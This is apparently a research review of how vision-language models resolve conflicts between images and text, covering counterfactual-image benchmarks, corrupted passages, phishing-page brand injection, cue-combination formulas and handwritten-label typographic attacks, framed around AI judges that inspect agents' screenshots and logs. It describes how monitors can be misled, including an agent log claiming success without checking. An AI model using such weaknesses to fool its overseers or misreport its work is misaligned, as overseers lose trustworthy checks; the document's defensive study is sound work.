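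The models made the most mistakes when an image contradicted a scientific or mathematical fact. One image shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy had written, most of the leading models answered 114. A model checking invoices could likewise report the correct total instead of the incorrect one printed on the page, which would hide the error it was meant to find.

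### Scores of newer models

In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' benchmark. The table compares these models' results with those of other recent models on the tests described above.

| Test | Model | Ordinary images | Altered or unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
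| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| CounterCount, average of 16 models | | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Vo and colleagues, 128 questions | GPT-6 Luna | | 50.8% |
| Vo and colleagues, 128 questions | Claude Haiku 5.5 | | 62.8% |
| Vo and colleagues, 128 questions | Qwen3.8-27B | | 74.7% |

Models have clearly improved since 2025, when the average on the full benchmark was 17.05%, although a sample of 128 questions allows only a rough comparison. General ability doesn't predict these scores well. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on CounterCount's ordinary images but scored below average on the altered ones. The open Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1% on the altered images. The CounterCount scores are for models with reasoning turned off, so Sonnet 5 might do better in normal use.

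Zhang and colleagues also raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 74.7% to 91.1% by editing its weights. One edit, which imitates a magnified view of the image, raised the score to 78.4%, and a second, which makes the model follow a counting procedure, added the rest. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing what the model did with the image, which fits Ling and colleagues' conclusion. The edits were developed on other questions from the same benchmark, so they would probably help less on unfamiliar tasks. On five benchmarks not used to develop them, the average gain was 6.1 points.

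### Rare images and the work of an inspector

One objection to these tests is that the usual answer is nearly always right. Almost every dog has four legs, and what looks like a fifth is usually a shadow or another dog. Bayes' rule expresses this:

P(five legs | image) / P(four legs | image) = [ P(image | five) / P(image | four) ] × [ P(five) / P(four) ]

If one dog in 100,000 has five legs, five is the better answer only when the image is more than 100,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. On this view, four is a reasonable answer, and the tests are full of cases that a model will almost never encounter in ordinary use.

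This defense is weak because the images were clear enough that people had little trouble with them. If it were right, a warning should also help a great deal, because the models would then have reason to expect strange images. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so a reasonable allowance for rarity explains only a small part of the errors.

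The objection is weaker still for inspectors, whose job is to find the unusual cases. Suppose a model checks photographs of 1,000 assembled products, ten of which lack a part. If it reports the usual number of parts for 65% of the faulty products, about the rate in CounterCount, that is its false acceptance rate, and it will pass six or seven of the ten. It could still judge more than 99% of all the products correctly.

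A more serious limitation is that the images are artificial. Image generators can leave visible flaws, and nobody knows how closely a model's expectations about animals resemble its expectations about software. A declined payment is much less surprising than a five-legged dog, so a judge may report it more readily. But sometimes the only sign of a failed payment is that the page has no confirmation number, and the models in CounterCount overlooked missing parts most often.

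## Tests with a written passage that contradicts the image

When a model counts four legs on a five-legged dog, the error comes from what it learned in training, since the prompt contains no misleading text. Other experiments add a short passage that contradicts the image and record whether the model's answer matches the passage or the image. An agent's log can contradict its screenshots in the same way.

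### Matching, corrupted and irrelevant passages

Deng and colleagues, who coined the term "blind faith in text", tested ten models on 5,500 questions, with 1,000 each about everyday photographs, scanned documents and mathematical figures, and 2,500 about the brands of websites. Every question came with three kinds of text: a matching passage that supported the correct answer, a corrupted passage that supported a wrong one, and an irrelevant passage from an unrelated Wikipedia article. For a photograph of a pizza with green pepper on it, the corrupted passage described broccoli. The matching passages are needed because a model that ignored all text would still do well on the other two kinds.

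To check the passages, the researchers gave some of them to models without the images. GPT-4o answered 90% of the photograph questions correctly from the matching passages and 18% from the corrupted ones. In the main test, they put a sentence before each passage warning the model that the text might contain errors.

The researchers kept only the questions on which a model's image-only and passage-only answers differed, and calculated

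text preference ratio = p_text ÷ (p_text + p_image)

Here p_text is the share of these questions on which the model's answer given both sources matches its passage-only answer, and p_image is the share on which it matches its image-only answer. Say a model follows the image on 50 of 100 such questions, follows the passage on 30 and gives some other answer on 20. The ratio excludes those 20, so it is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 37.5%.

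### How often the models of 2024 followed a wrong passage

When photographs were paired with corrupted passages, the ratio ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. All ten models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The table shows only the photograph results, for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, corrupted passage | Text preference ratio, corrupted | Text preference ratio, matching |
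|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

When a matching passage disagrees with a model's answer from the image, the model has usually misread the image and should follow the passage. Ideally, a model would therefore have a high ratio for matching passages and a low one for corrupted passages. The gap between the two ratios is about 40 points for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. It is almost zero for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which followed the passage about equally often whether the passage was right or wrong.

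The loss of accuracy is a safer measure of harm than the ratio, as Qwen2-VL-7B's results show. With corrupted passages, its ratio is close to GPT-4o's, but it lost 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost only eight. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither single-source answer, and Qwen2-VL-7B probably gave many of these. Some may have followed the passage in different words, which didn't count as a match because the comparison required identical wording.

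The ratio for corrupted passages also varied with the kind of image. Claude Sonnet's was 3.2% on documents and 29.1% on mathematical figures, and GPT-4o's was 18.0% and 49.0%. Both models followed the text most often on the mathematical figures, which they also read much less accurately to begin with. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratio was above 84% on all three kinds of image.

### Identifying a website's brand

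The website test used phishing pages, which imitate the sites of well-known companies to steal passwords. One way to detect such a page is to identify the brand it displays and compare the page's address with that brand's official address. For the corrupted version, Deng and colleagues added the name of an invented brand to the code that each model received with the screenshot. If a model reports the invented brand, the check fails because that brand has no official address. The attacker writes the page's code, so the inspected party controls the text.

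The strongest models were almost unaffected. Claude Sonnet's accuracy stayed at 90.2%, GPT-4o's rose slightly from 88.7% to 89.8%, and both had text preference ratios below 1%. Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, and Phi-3.5 from 84.4% to 60.7%. Qwen2-VL-7B lost only three points here, although it had lost 35 on photographs.

The instructions may explain part of this resistance, because they described the screenshot as the primary evidence and warned that the text could contain noise or attacks. Even with these instructions, text that didn't contradict the image could lower accuracy. When unrelated Wikipedia text replaced the code, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 78.6% to below 20%. The same model had almost completely ignored irrelevant passages beside photographs, so its result on one task would have been a poor predictor of its result on the other.

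### Size, order, relevance and certainty

Larger models did somewhat better. The versions of LLaVA-NeXT with about 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters had ratios of 85.5%, 74.4% and 67.6% for corrupted passages beside photographs. The 13-billion version was better than the 7-billion one at distinguishing matching passages from corrupted ones, since its ratio for matching passages stayed at about 86%. In the 34-billion version, both ratios were about seven points lower again, so it relied less on text in general but was no better at telling which text to follow. It still lost almost half its accuracy when the passage was corrupted.

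Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image, with all three kinds of passage. To study relevance, the researchers used a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. None of the passages was related to the image, but models still followed the highest-ranked passages more often than the lower-ranked ones, and Molmo-7B-D's ratio for the top passages exceeded 10%. A judge could likewise follow a log more often when it uses the same terms as the judge's task description, whether or not the log is accurate.

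The most informative factor was certainty, which Deng and colleagues defined as

certainty = [ ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | input, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]^(1/L)

Researchers measured a model's certainty as the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its own answer, once with only the passage and once with only the image. Models tended to follow the passage when certainty was high for the passage and low for the image, and to follow the image when the reverse was true. When both certainties were low, they often gave an answer that matched neither. Instructions to focus on the image helped only slightly, while further training helped much more.

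The researchers also offer a mathematical explanation based on training data. Suppose a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples with images. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on its expected error includes

- M/(N + M) · ε for text-only inputs
- N/(N + M) · ε for inputs with images

where ε is the largest possible difference between the model's expected losses on the two kinds of data. With nine text-only examples for every one with an image, these terms are 0.1ε and 0.9ε, so the model may be much worse with images. This is suggestive at best. An upper bound limits how large an error can be without showing how large it is, and a model that is worse with images need not follow text when the two conflict. The argument also has trouble with models that prefer images, since these too build on language models trained mainly on text.

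### Models that favor the image

Several later studies did find models that favor images. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with wrong captions and asked four models to report either what the image showed or what the caption described. A model that favors images will get the second question wrong, and InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often did, reporting the contents of the image instead. Hua and colleagues call this "blind faith" in the image. Qwen2.5-VL answered both questions about equally well on most sets of pictures, but tended to report the caption on two sets whose pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels.

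*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. Each of its 1,000 examples combined a sentence, a picture and a recording about three different subjects, and the model had to choose what the example was mainly about. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture's subject 72% of the time and the sentence's 7% of the time. Eight of the ten models chose the picture in more than half of the examples. Without the recording, all ten favored the picture over the sentence. The question has no correct answer, though, and a model could reasonably treat a picture as the main content and a single sentence as an addition to it. Models might show a different preference when asked about a specific fact, such as an invoice number.

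The same model can also favor text on one task and images on another. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) took the percentage of answers that followed the image and subtracted the percentage that followed the text. The result ranged from +56.8 to −74.4 points, depending on the model and the task. In one task, models had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, given a drawing and a table of links that led to different answers. They mostly followed the table when there were few links, but with 32 or more, most models followed only the drawing, presumably because a long table is hard to trace. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), all three models favor text on one set of conflicts, while the two Qwen models favor the image on two other sets.

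A single preference figure therefore mixes a model's general leaning with the difficulty of the particular text and images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, separated the two by varying the difficulty of each source. For a question about the color of a square, they could make the square small and partly hidden, or write a text from which the model had to infer the color. They measured a model's uncertainty as the entropy H of its answer, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. Then they compared the two sources with

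ΔH = 2 (H_text − H_image) ÷ (H_text + H_image)

If H_text is 0.2 and H_image is 0.6, ΔH is −1, so the text is easier for the model than the image. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose.

A model's balance point is the value of ΔH at which it follows the text and the image equally often, which is zero for a model with no leaning. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed both equally often. The LLaVA models' balance points were near or above zero. Simple counts of which source a model followed can hide differences in leaning. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but only because these images were easier for it. At equal difficulty, Qwen2.5-VL leaned more strongly toward images.

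### A formula for combining text and image

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) develops a formula that predicts how strongly a model will favor the text in each case. The formula comes from research on human perception, which found that people who see and touch the same object combine the two senses and rely more on the clearer one.

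The formula applies to a question with two candidate answers, one supported by the text and one by the image. It describes a model's preference between them as

s = ln [ P(text answer) ÷ P(image answer) ]

A positive s favors the text answer, a negative s favors the image answer, and zero means no preference. If these two answers are the only options, the probability of the text answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

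The researchers measure this preference three times before they show the model both sources. The question alone gives the prior, which is the model's language prior for these two answers. The question with the text gives s_T, and the question with the image gives s_V. Both s_T and s_V already include the prior, so they subtract it to find what each source adds:

e_T = s_T − prior
e_V = s_V − prior

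Here e_T is the evidence from the text and e_V is the evidence from the image. By Bayes' rule, if the two sources are independent once the answer is fixed, an ideal observer would simply add everything up, so that s = e_T + e_V + prior. Real models may give one source more influence than the other, so the formula includes two weights:

s = b_T · e_T + b_V · e_V + prior

The weight b_T applies to the text and b_V to the image. A weight of 1 means a source has as much influence when paired with the other source as it has alone, and a weight of 0 means the model ignores it. For a given model and set of questions, the weights stay the same across examples while the evidence varies, so the researchers have to fit only these two numbers to the data.

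The payment example, with invented values, shows how the formula works. On whether the payment went through, the log supports yes and the screenshot supports no. The prior is 0.5, a slight expectation of success. The log provides evidence e_T = 3 and the screenshot e_V = −2, with a minus sign because it points the other way. The judge gives more weight to images, with b_T = 0.6 and b_V = 1. Then

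s = 0.6 × 3 + 1 × (−2) + 0.5 = 0.3

and the probability that the judge answers yes is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57%. Now suppose that the screenshot is blurred, which halves its evidence to −1. The preference rises to 1.8 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the probability of a yes rises to 79%. Neither the log nor the weights have changed.

Other rules would give different predictions from the same measurements. A judge that followed only the source it was more certain of would use s_T = 3.5 and ignore the screenshot. An ideal observer would set both weights to 1.

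| Rule | Chance of "yes", clear screenshot | Chance of "yes", blurred screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only the more certain source | 97% | 97% |
| Add the evidence with equal weights | 82% | 92% |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 57% | 79% |

### Testing the formula against other rules

Barua and colleagues tested these rules on 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes. For the documents and photographs, they reused conflicting passages from Deng and colleagues' benchmark. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to severe, and replaced words in each passage with random ones, also at six levels, from none of the words to all of them. Combining these levels gave 36 conditions for every question.

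They fitted the weights on the 11 conditions in which at most one source was damaged, then predicted the preferences for new questions in the other 25, where both were damaged. The table shows how well each rule predicted them for four small open models. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
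|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the more certain source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Equal weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights, adjustable prior and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The formula with fitted weights fits the models' behavior clearly better than the two simpler rules. The models therefore blend their sources instead of choosing one, and they don't give both sources full weight. More complicated rules fit almost no better. The formula fits Gemma3-4B less well than the other models.

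Adding an interaction term, which would let the text's influence depend on what the image shows, did not improve the formula's predictions. This is worrying for oversight. A human inspector who sees an error banner and then reads in the log that the payment succeeded would probably start to doubt the log. In these models, a clear image seems to outweigh a contradictory text without reducing the weight they give the text.

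Barua and colleagues repeated the test with different kinds of damage to check whether the formula fit more than the first kind. They blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to stay fluent but support their answers less strongly. The unchanged weights from the first experiment predicted the new preferences almost as well as freshly fitted ones, with a difference in R² of at most 0.021. This is good evidence that the weights describe something stable about a model's behavior on a set of questions.

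### Following the text while giving images more weight

Under this formula, a model can give the image more weight than the text and still follow the text. Qwen3.5-4B does this on questions about real-world scenes, with weights of 0.48 for the text and 0.71 for the image. But when both sources are undamaged, the average evidence is 4.77 from the text and only −1.65 from the image. The text therefore contributes 0.48 × 4.77, or about 2.3, and the image contributes 0.71 × −1.65, or about −1.2. The average prior is close to zero, so the model follows the text.

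The text evidence is stronger because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to find and interpret the answer in the image. Across all four models and all three sets of questions, the average evidence from undamaged text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from undamaged images. The gap is smaller for documents because they also contain their answers in writing. For Qwen3.5-4B, the text and image evidence almost cancel out there, and the model leans toward the image.

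Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash give text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images. Gemma3-4B weights the two about equally or slightly favors text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives text up to 1.45 times as much weight. Barua and colleagues also fitted the formula to larger versions of three of the models. The larger Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL models give relatively less weight to text than the smaller ones, which agrees with the modest effect of size that Deng and colleagues found.

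Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" largely results from stronger textual evidence. This is plausible, but they didn't fit the formula to the models that Deng and colleagues tested, so nobody knows how much of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's 85.5% came from clear passages and how much from a heavy weight on text. The comparison by Barua and colleagues may also exaggerate the strength of the text. With only the passage, the models preferred the text answer in 92% to 96% of cases, but with only the undamaged image, they preferred the supposed image answer in 69% to 91%. In the remaining image cases, the models misread the image or it was unclear, which lowers the average evidence from images.

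Following the stronger evidence is often sensible in these experiments, because the models have no information about who wrote the passage. But e_T measures how clearly a text supports an answer, not whether its author is reliable. A log that ends in "payment complete" therefore counts as very clear evidence even if the agent wrote that line without checking. A judge should give little weight to a claim from the agent it is inspecting, and it can't do that if it gives all text the same fixed weight. Experiments that show such logs to judges test this problem directly.

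### Blurred documents and charts

A small loss of image quality can change the answer. On documents, mild blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image answer to the text answer, while the change on the other two sets was more gradual. Blur makes fine print unreadable before it hides large objects. Barua and colleagues also shrank the documents before blurring them, from about 4.2 million pixels on average to fewer than 300,000. The same blur would probably affect a full-size scan less, but a judge that receives reduced screenshots could have the same problem.

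The loss can be hard to notice in tests that use only images. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 receives only the image, its accuracy declines gradually as the blur increases. With a contradictory text beside the image, the same blur shifts its answers sharply from the image to the text. This can happen because, in the formula, a slight weakening of the image is enough to make s positive when the contributions of text and image nearly cancel, even though the model could still answer correctly from the image alone. A company that tests its judge on slightly blurred screenshots without logs could therefore get good results even if the judge follows the logs when they contradict the screenshots.

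Recent commercial models behave in a similar way. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, created 229 conflicts between a chart and a written report that gave a different answer to the same question. When the chart was lightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in 3.5% of the answers that matched one of the sources, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in 14.4%. Both followed the report much more often when the blur was moderate. The prompt stated that the sources conflicted and that neither took priority, so the models had no reason to treat the report as a description of the chart.

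Despite the low figures for lightly blurred charts, GPT-5.6-Luna favored plain text over writing in an image in another experiment. Ghosh and colleagues gave it a picture of one written arithmetic problem and the plain text of a different one, both perfectly legible. Of the answers that matched either problem, about 60% to 66% matched the one in plain text. The researchers ran GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning and Gemini-3.5-Flash with minimal reasoning, so more reasoning might change these results.

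### What a forced choice leaves out

All the evidence for the formula comes from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The formula fits the three larger versions, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, about as well as the smaller ones, with an R² between 0.76 and 0.87. It requires the probability that a model assigns to a specific answer, which the interfaces used for GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash don't provide. For those two models, Ghosh and colleagues could only count which source each reply followed.

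The probabilities also don't perfectly predict a model's final answer. Barua and colleagues let the four small models reason about a sample of the questions and then choose one of the two answers. When a model chose consistently, its choice agreed with the measured preference in 75% to 82% of cases. Agreement was highest, at 82% to 94%, when the preference was strong. The formula predicts the final answer much less reliably in a close case, like the clear screenshot in the payment example.

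A choice between two answers also leaves out the response an inspector most needs, which is to report that the sources disagree. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat this as the ideal response to a mismatch, and a few of the models they tested gave both answers to some simple problems without being asked to look for a conflict. The formula doesn't include this response. At s = 0.3, it describes a judge that approves the failed payment 57% of the time and rejects it otherwise. A better judge would notice that the log and the screenshot can't both be right and send the case to a person.

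## Tests with misleading words inside the picture

A company can withhold the agent's log from its judge, but the screenshots will still contain words. To test when words in an image mislead a model, researchers photograph an object next to a word that names something else. If the model answers with that word, it has read the text correctly but misidentified the object.

### Handwritten labels and CLIP

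Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that many individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in CLIP's vision encoder responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One responded to a photograph of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The researchers suspected that writing alone could change how CLIP classified an object, so they put wrong labels on household items such as an apple, and the labels often changed CLIP's answer. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, introduced the name "typographic attacks" and pointed out that they need "no more technology than pen and paper."

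Goh and colleagues then added words digitally to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. Without the words, a classifier built on CLIP identified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. In tests of four false categories, the words made it choose the false category for 36% to 95% of the photographs, although the added text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words with a strong effect, so an ordinary label would probably mislead CLIP less often.

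People have a milder form of the same problem. In the Stroop effect, they name the color of a word more slowly and make more mistakes when the word spells a different color. CLIP had a very high error rate on the same task. Goh and colleagues note that people can slow down when a task is hard, which CLIP can't do.

### One photograph in three versions

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of real photographs for this purpose. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or short phrase. The set contains 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, with 206 different words.

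Each photograph has two matched versions. In the first, a patch of the note's own color covers the writing, leaving the note blank. This version shows whether a model can recognize the object at all, and whether the note itself or the quality of the photograph causes errors. In the second, the same word appears in a standard digital font, which shows whether the effect depends on handwriting.

The test has only two possible answers, the object and the written word. Encoders choose between them by comparing vectors, while full vision-language models answer a multiple-choice question about what the image shows. If the writing only made a model guess at random, it would still be right about half the time, so accuracy well below 50% means the model tended to follow the word. A drop of a few points is harder to interpret, because the test has no version with meaningless writing on the note for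 comparison.

Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and digital words by 36. The average includes some weakly trained encoders that lost nothing. Among encoders that scored above 90% with the writing covered, accuracy with the handwritten word visible averaged about 69%.

The table shows one encoder from OpenAI's CLIP series, one from the later SigLIP series, and nine full models.

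| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (encoder) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 (encoder) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
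| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

When the writing is covered, these models perform almost equally well, so a company that tested candidate judges only on ordinary photographs would have no reason to prefer GPT-4o to LLaVA. Even the two best models made many times more errors when the writing was visible, though their drops in accuracy look small. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate rose about thirteenfold, from 0.7% to 8.9%, and GPT-4o's rose about sixfold.

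The stronger encoders gave the same result, right or wrong, for handwritten and digital words on about 85% of the photographs, and the full models did so on 81%. This supports the common practice of adding words by computer, which is much less work than taking new photographs. For encoders, though, digital words are clearly more misleading than handwritten ones.

Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence telling the full models not to be fooled by misleading words in the picture, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. Warnings also helped little in CounterCount, the test with altered numbers of parts.

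GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. Researchers have also studied other tasks. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) covers models that check images for signs of AI generation, and *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) studies the problem in video with sound.

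### How encoders become vulnerable

Training data makes a large difference even when the encoder's design stays the same. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of the ViT-B-16 encoder trained on different data. With the writing covered, all the versions below scored about 98% or 99%.

| Training data | Accuracy with handwritten word |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, filtered for text related to ImageNet categories | 91.8% |
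| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered by an OpenAI CLIP model | 71.2% |
| DataComp, large version | 80.1% |
| DataComp, extra-large version | 68.4% |
| OpenAI's own data | 39.7% |

CommonPool is a collection of image–text pairs from the web. An encoder trained on pairs selected by an existing CLIP model scored 17 points lower than one trained on the unfiltered collection. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter passes on the older model's weakness. A likely reason is that a CLIP model gives a high score to any picture that contains the words of its own caption, so it keeps many such pictures.

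The two DataComp versions suggest that more training can also make an encoder easier to mislead. The least trained encoders in the study recognized only about 73% to 76% of the objects with the writing covered, and showing the handwritten words made almost no difference. These encoders had presumably not learned to read, so they couldn't confuse a word with the thing it names.

Smaller patches seem to have a similar effect. Among encoders trained on the same data, one with patches of 32 × 32 pixels scored 74.7% with the handwritten words, while those with 14 × 14 patches scored between 61.9% and 70.9%. Smaller patches make small writing easier to resolve. The encoder's number of parameters had no clear relation to its accuracy.

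### When to read and when to ignore

An encoder that can't read would do well on SCAM, but *RIO-Bench*, from *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025), also tests reading. It has two questions for each of 3,166 photographs that contain writing, one about an object in the scene and one about the writing. Other versions of the photographs add a misleading word. For the object question, this word names something that isn't there. For the writing question, it contradicts the correct answer but leaves the original writing visible. A good model ignores all the writing for the first question and reads the right piece of it for the second.

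The object questions have four options, and the misleading word is one of the wrong ones. The writing questions are open-ended, and the score for each depends on how many of ten human answers match the model's.

| Model | Object, clean | Object, misleading word | Writing, clean | Writing, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
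| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |

Misleading words lowered the models' scores by 20 to 41 points on the object questions but only 4 to 9 points on the writing questions. The models seem better at picking the right text than at recognizing that a question isn't about text. The two kinds of question have different formats and scoring, so this comparison is only approximate.

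Added words lowered scores more when they were closer in meaning to the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.5% when the added word was only distantly related to the real object and 58.0% when it was closely related. This is a problem for judges, because the labels on a screen usually concern the task the judge is checking. In the payment example, the grey "payment complete" on the progress bar is very closely related to that task.

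Waseda and colleagues also trained the models on such images. Training on object questions alone raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 68.3% to 97.6% on the object questions with misleading words. But its score on the clean writing questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%, because it had learned to ignore writing altogether. Training on both kinds of question gave 97.0% on the object questions and 53.2% on the writing questions, so a model can learn to resist misleading words and still read.

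These gains are probably larger than a company would see in practice. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.0% on clean images and 99.2% on images with closely related misleading words. A misleading word shouldn't make a question easier. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to rule out whichever option appeared as an added word. That rule works in this test but would work badly on real photographs, where most labels are correct.

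### Whether better readers are easier to mislead

The evidence is mixed on whether models that read better are easier to mislead. The encoders in SCAM seem to become more vulnerable as they learn to read, and Waseda and colleagues describe a trade-off between reading text and resisting misleading words. In their table, LLaVA-1.5-7B reads worst and loses the fewest points to misleading words. Yet Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models made the LLaVA family both better at reading and harder to mislead. All the LLaVA models in their table use the same encoder, a CLIP model that scores 33.9% by itself. Accuracy rises to 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and to 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one.

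These results are compatible if the encoder and the language model do different jobs. A word in the picture can mislead the model only if the encoder reads it. The language model then has to determine whether the word answers the question. Better reading would therefore make errors possible in more cases, but a better language model would make fewer of them.

Several other results fit this account. When Waseda and colleagues trained only the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on object questions with misleading words rose from 65.9% to 98.5%, and its reading ability barely declined. Training only the encoder lowered accuracy on the object questions to 62.3%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, training the encoder helped somewhat, but accuracy on the clean writing questions fell by nearly eight points. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had done better in their own test, the full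 model did not clearly improve.

In their 2026 work on typographic attacks, Liu and colleagues also intervened in the encoder, by weakening the attention heads that carry written words. This raised the accuracy of five CLIP encoders by 8 to 36 points, depending on the encoder and the set of images. A similar change to the encoders of seven full models raised their accuracy on RIO-Bench by less than two points.

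In the same tests, larger models did not always resist misleading words better. Without any intervention, the seven models scored between 44% and 70% on object questions with misleading words. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.1% and the 30-billion-parameter version 65.0%, although the larger version uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% with 8 billion parameters and 53.1% with 14 billion. In SCAM, too, Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model. A buyer therefore has to measure a judge's resistance to misleading words, because it can't be inferred from the judge's size or reading scores.

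### Reading a word without noticing how it looks

People often use a word's appearance to work out its role. A large bold line is probably a heading, a faint grey one may describe a step that hasn't happened yet, and a handwritten note isn't part of the product it sits on. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four-option questions about the appearance of text that the models could read almost perfectly.

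Thirteen of the models named the color correctly at least 89% of the time. None exceeded 33.6% at identifying whether the text was regular, bold, italic or bold italic. Random guessing would give 25%. Models tended to answer "regular" regardless of the actual style. Larger models were no better, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had the same overall score as the 72-billion one, about 51%.

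A judge might therefore notice that the last stage of the progress bar is grey but miss a distinction that depends on bold type. The images contained only a line of text on a plain background, and the questions drew attention to its appearance. The experiment didn't test whether models use color to decide what a label means.

### A robot that fetched the label

In SCAM and RIO-Bench, a misleading word leads only to a wrong answer. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested what happens when a robot acts on such an answer. In a simulated home, the robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The researchers added a sticker with the object's name on it and counted how often the robot picked up the wrong object.

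The sticker misled the robot in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). The robot took the sticker itself in 37 of them and an object in front of the sticker in the other three. It chose its target by using CLIP to compare each thing it saw with the name of the object, and it accepted anything with a similarity of at least 0.28. Real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the target's name scored about as high as the target, so no threshold could have accepted one and rejected the other.

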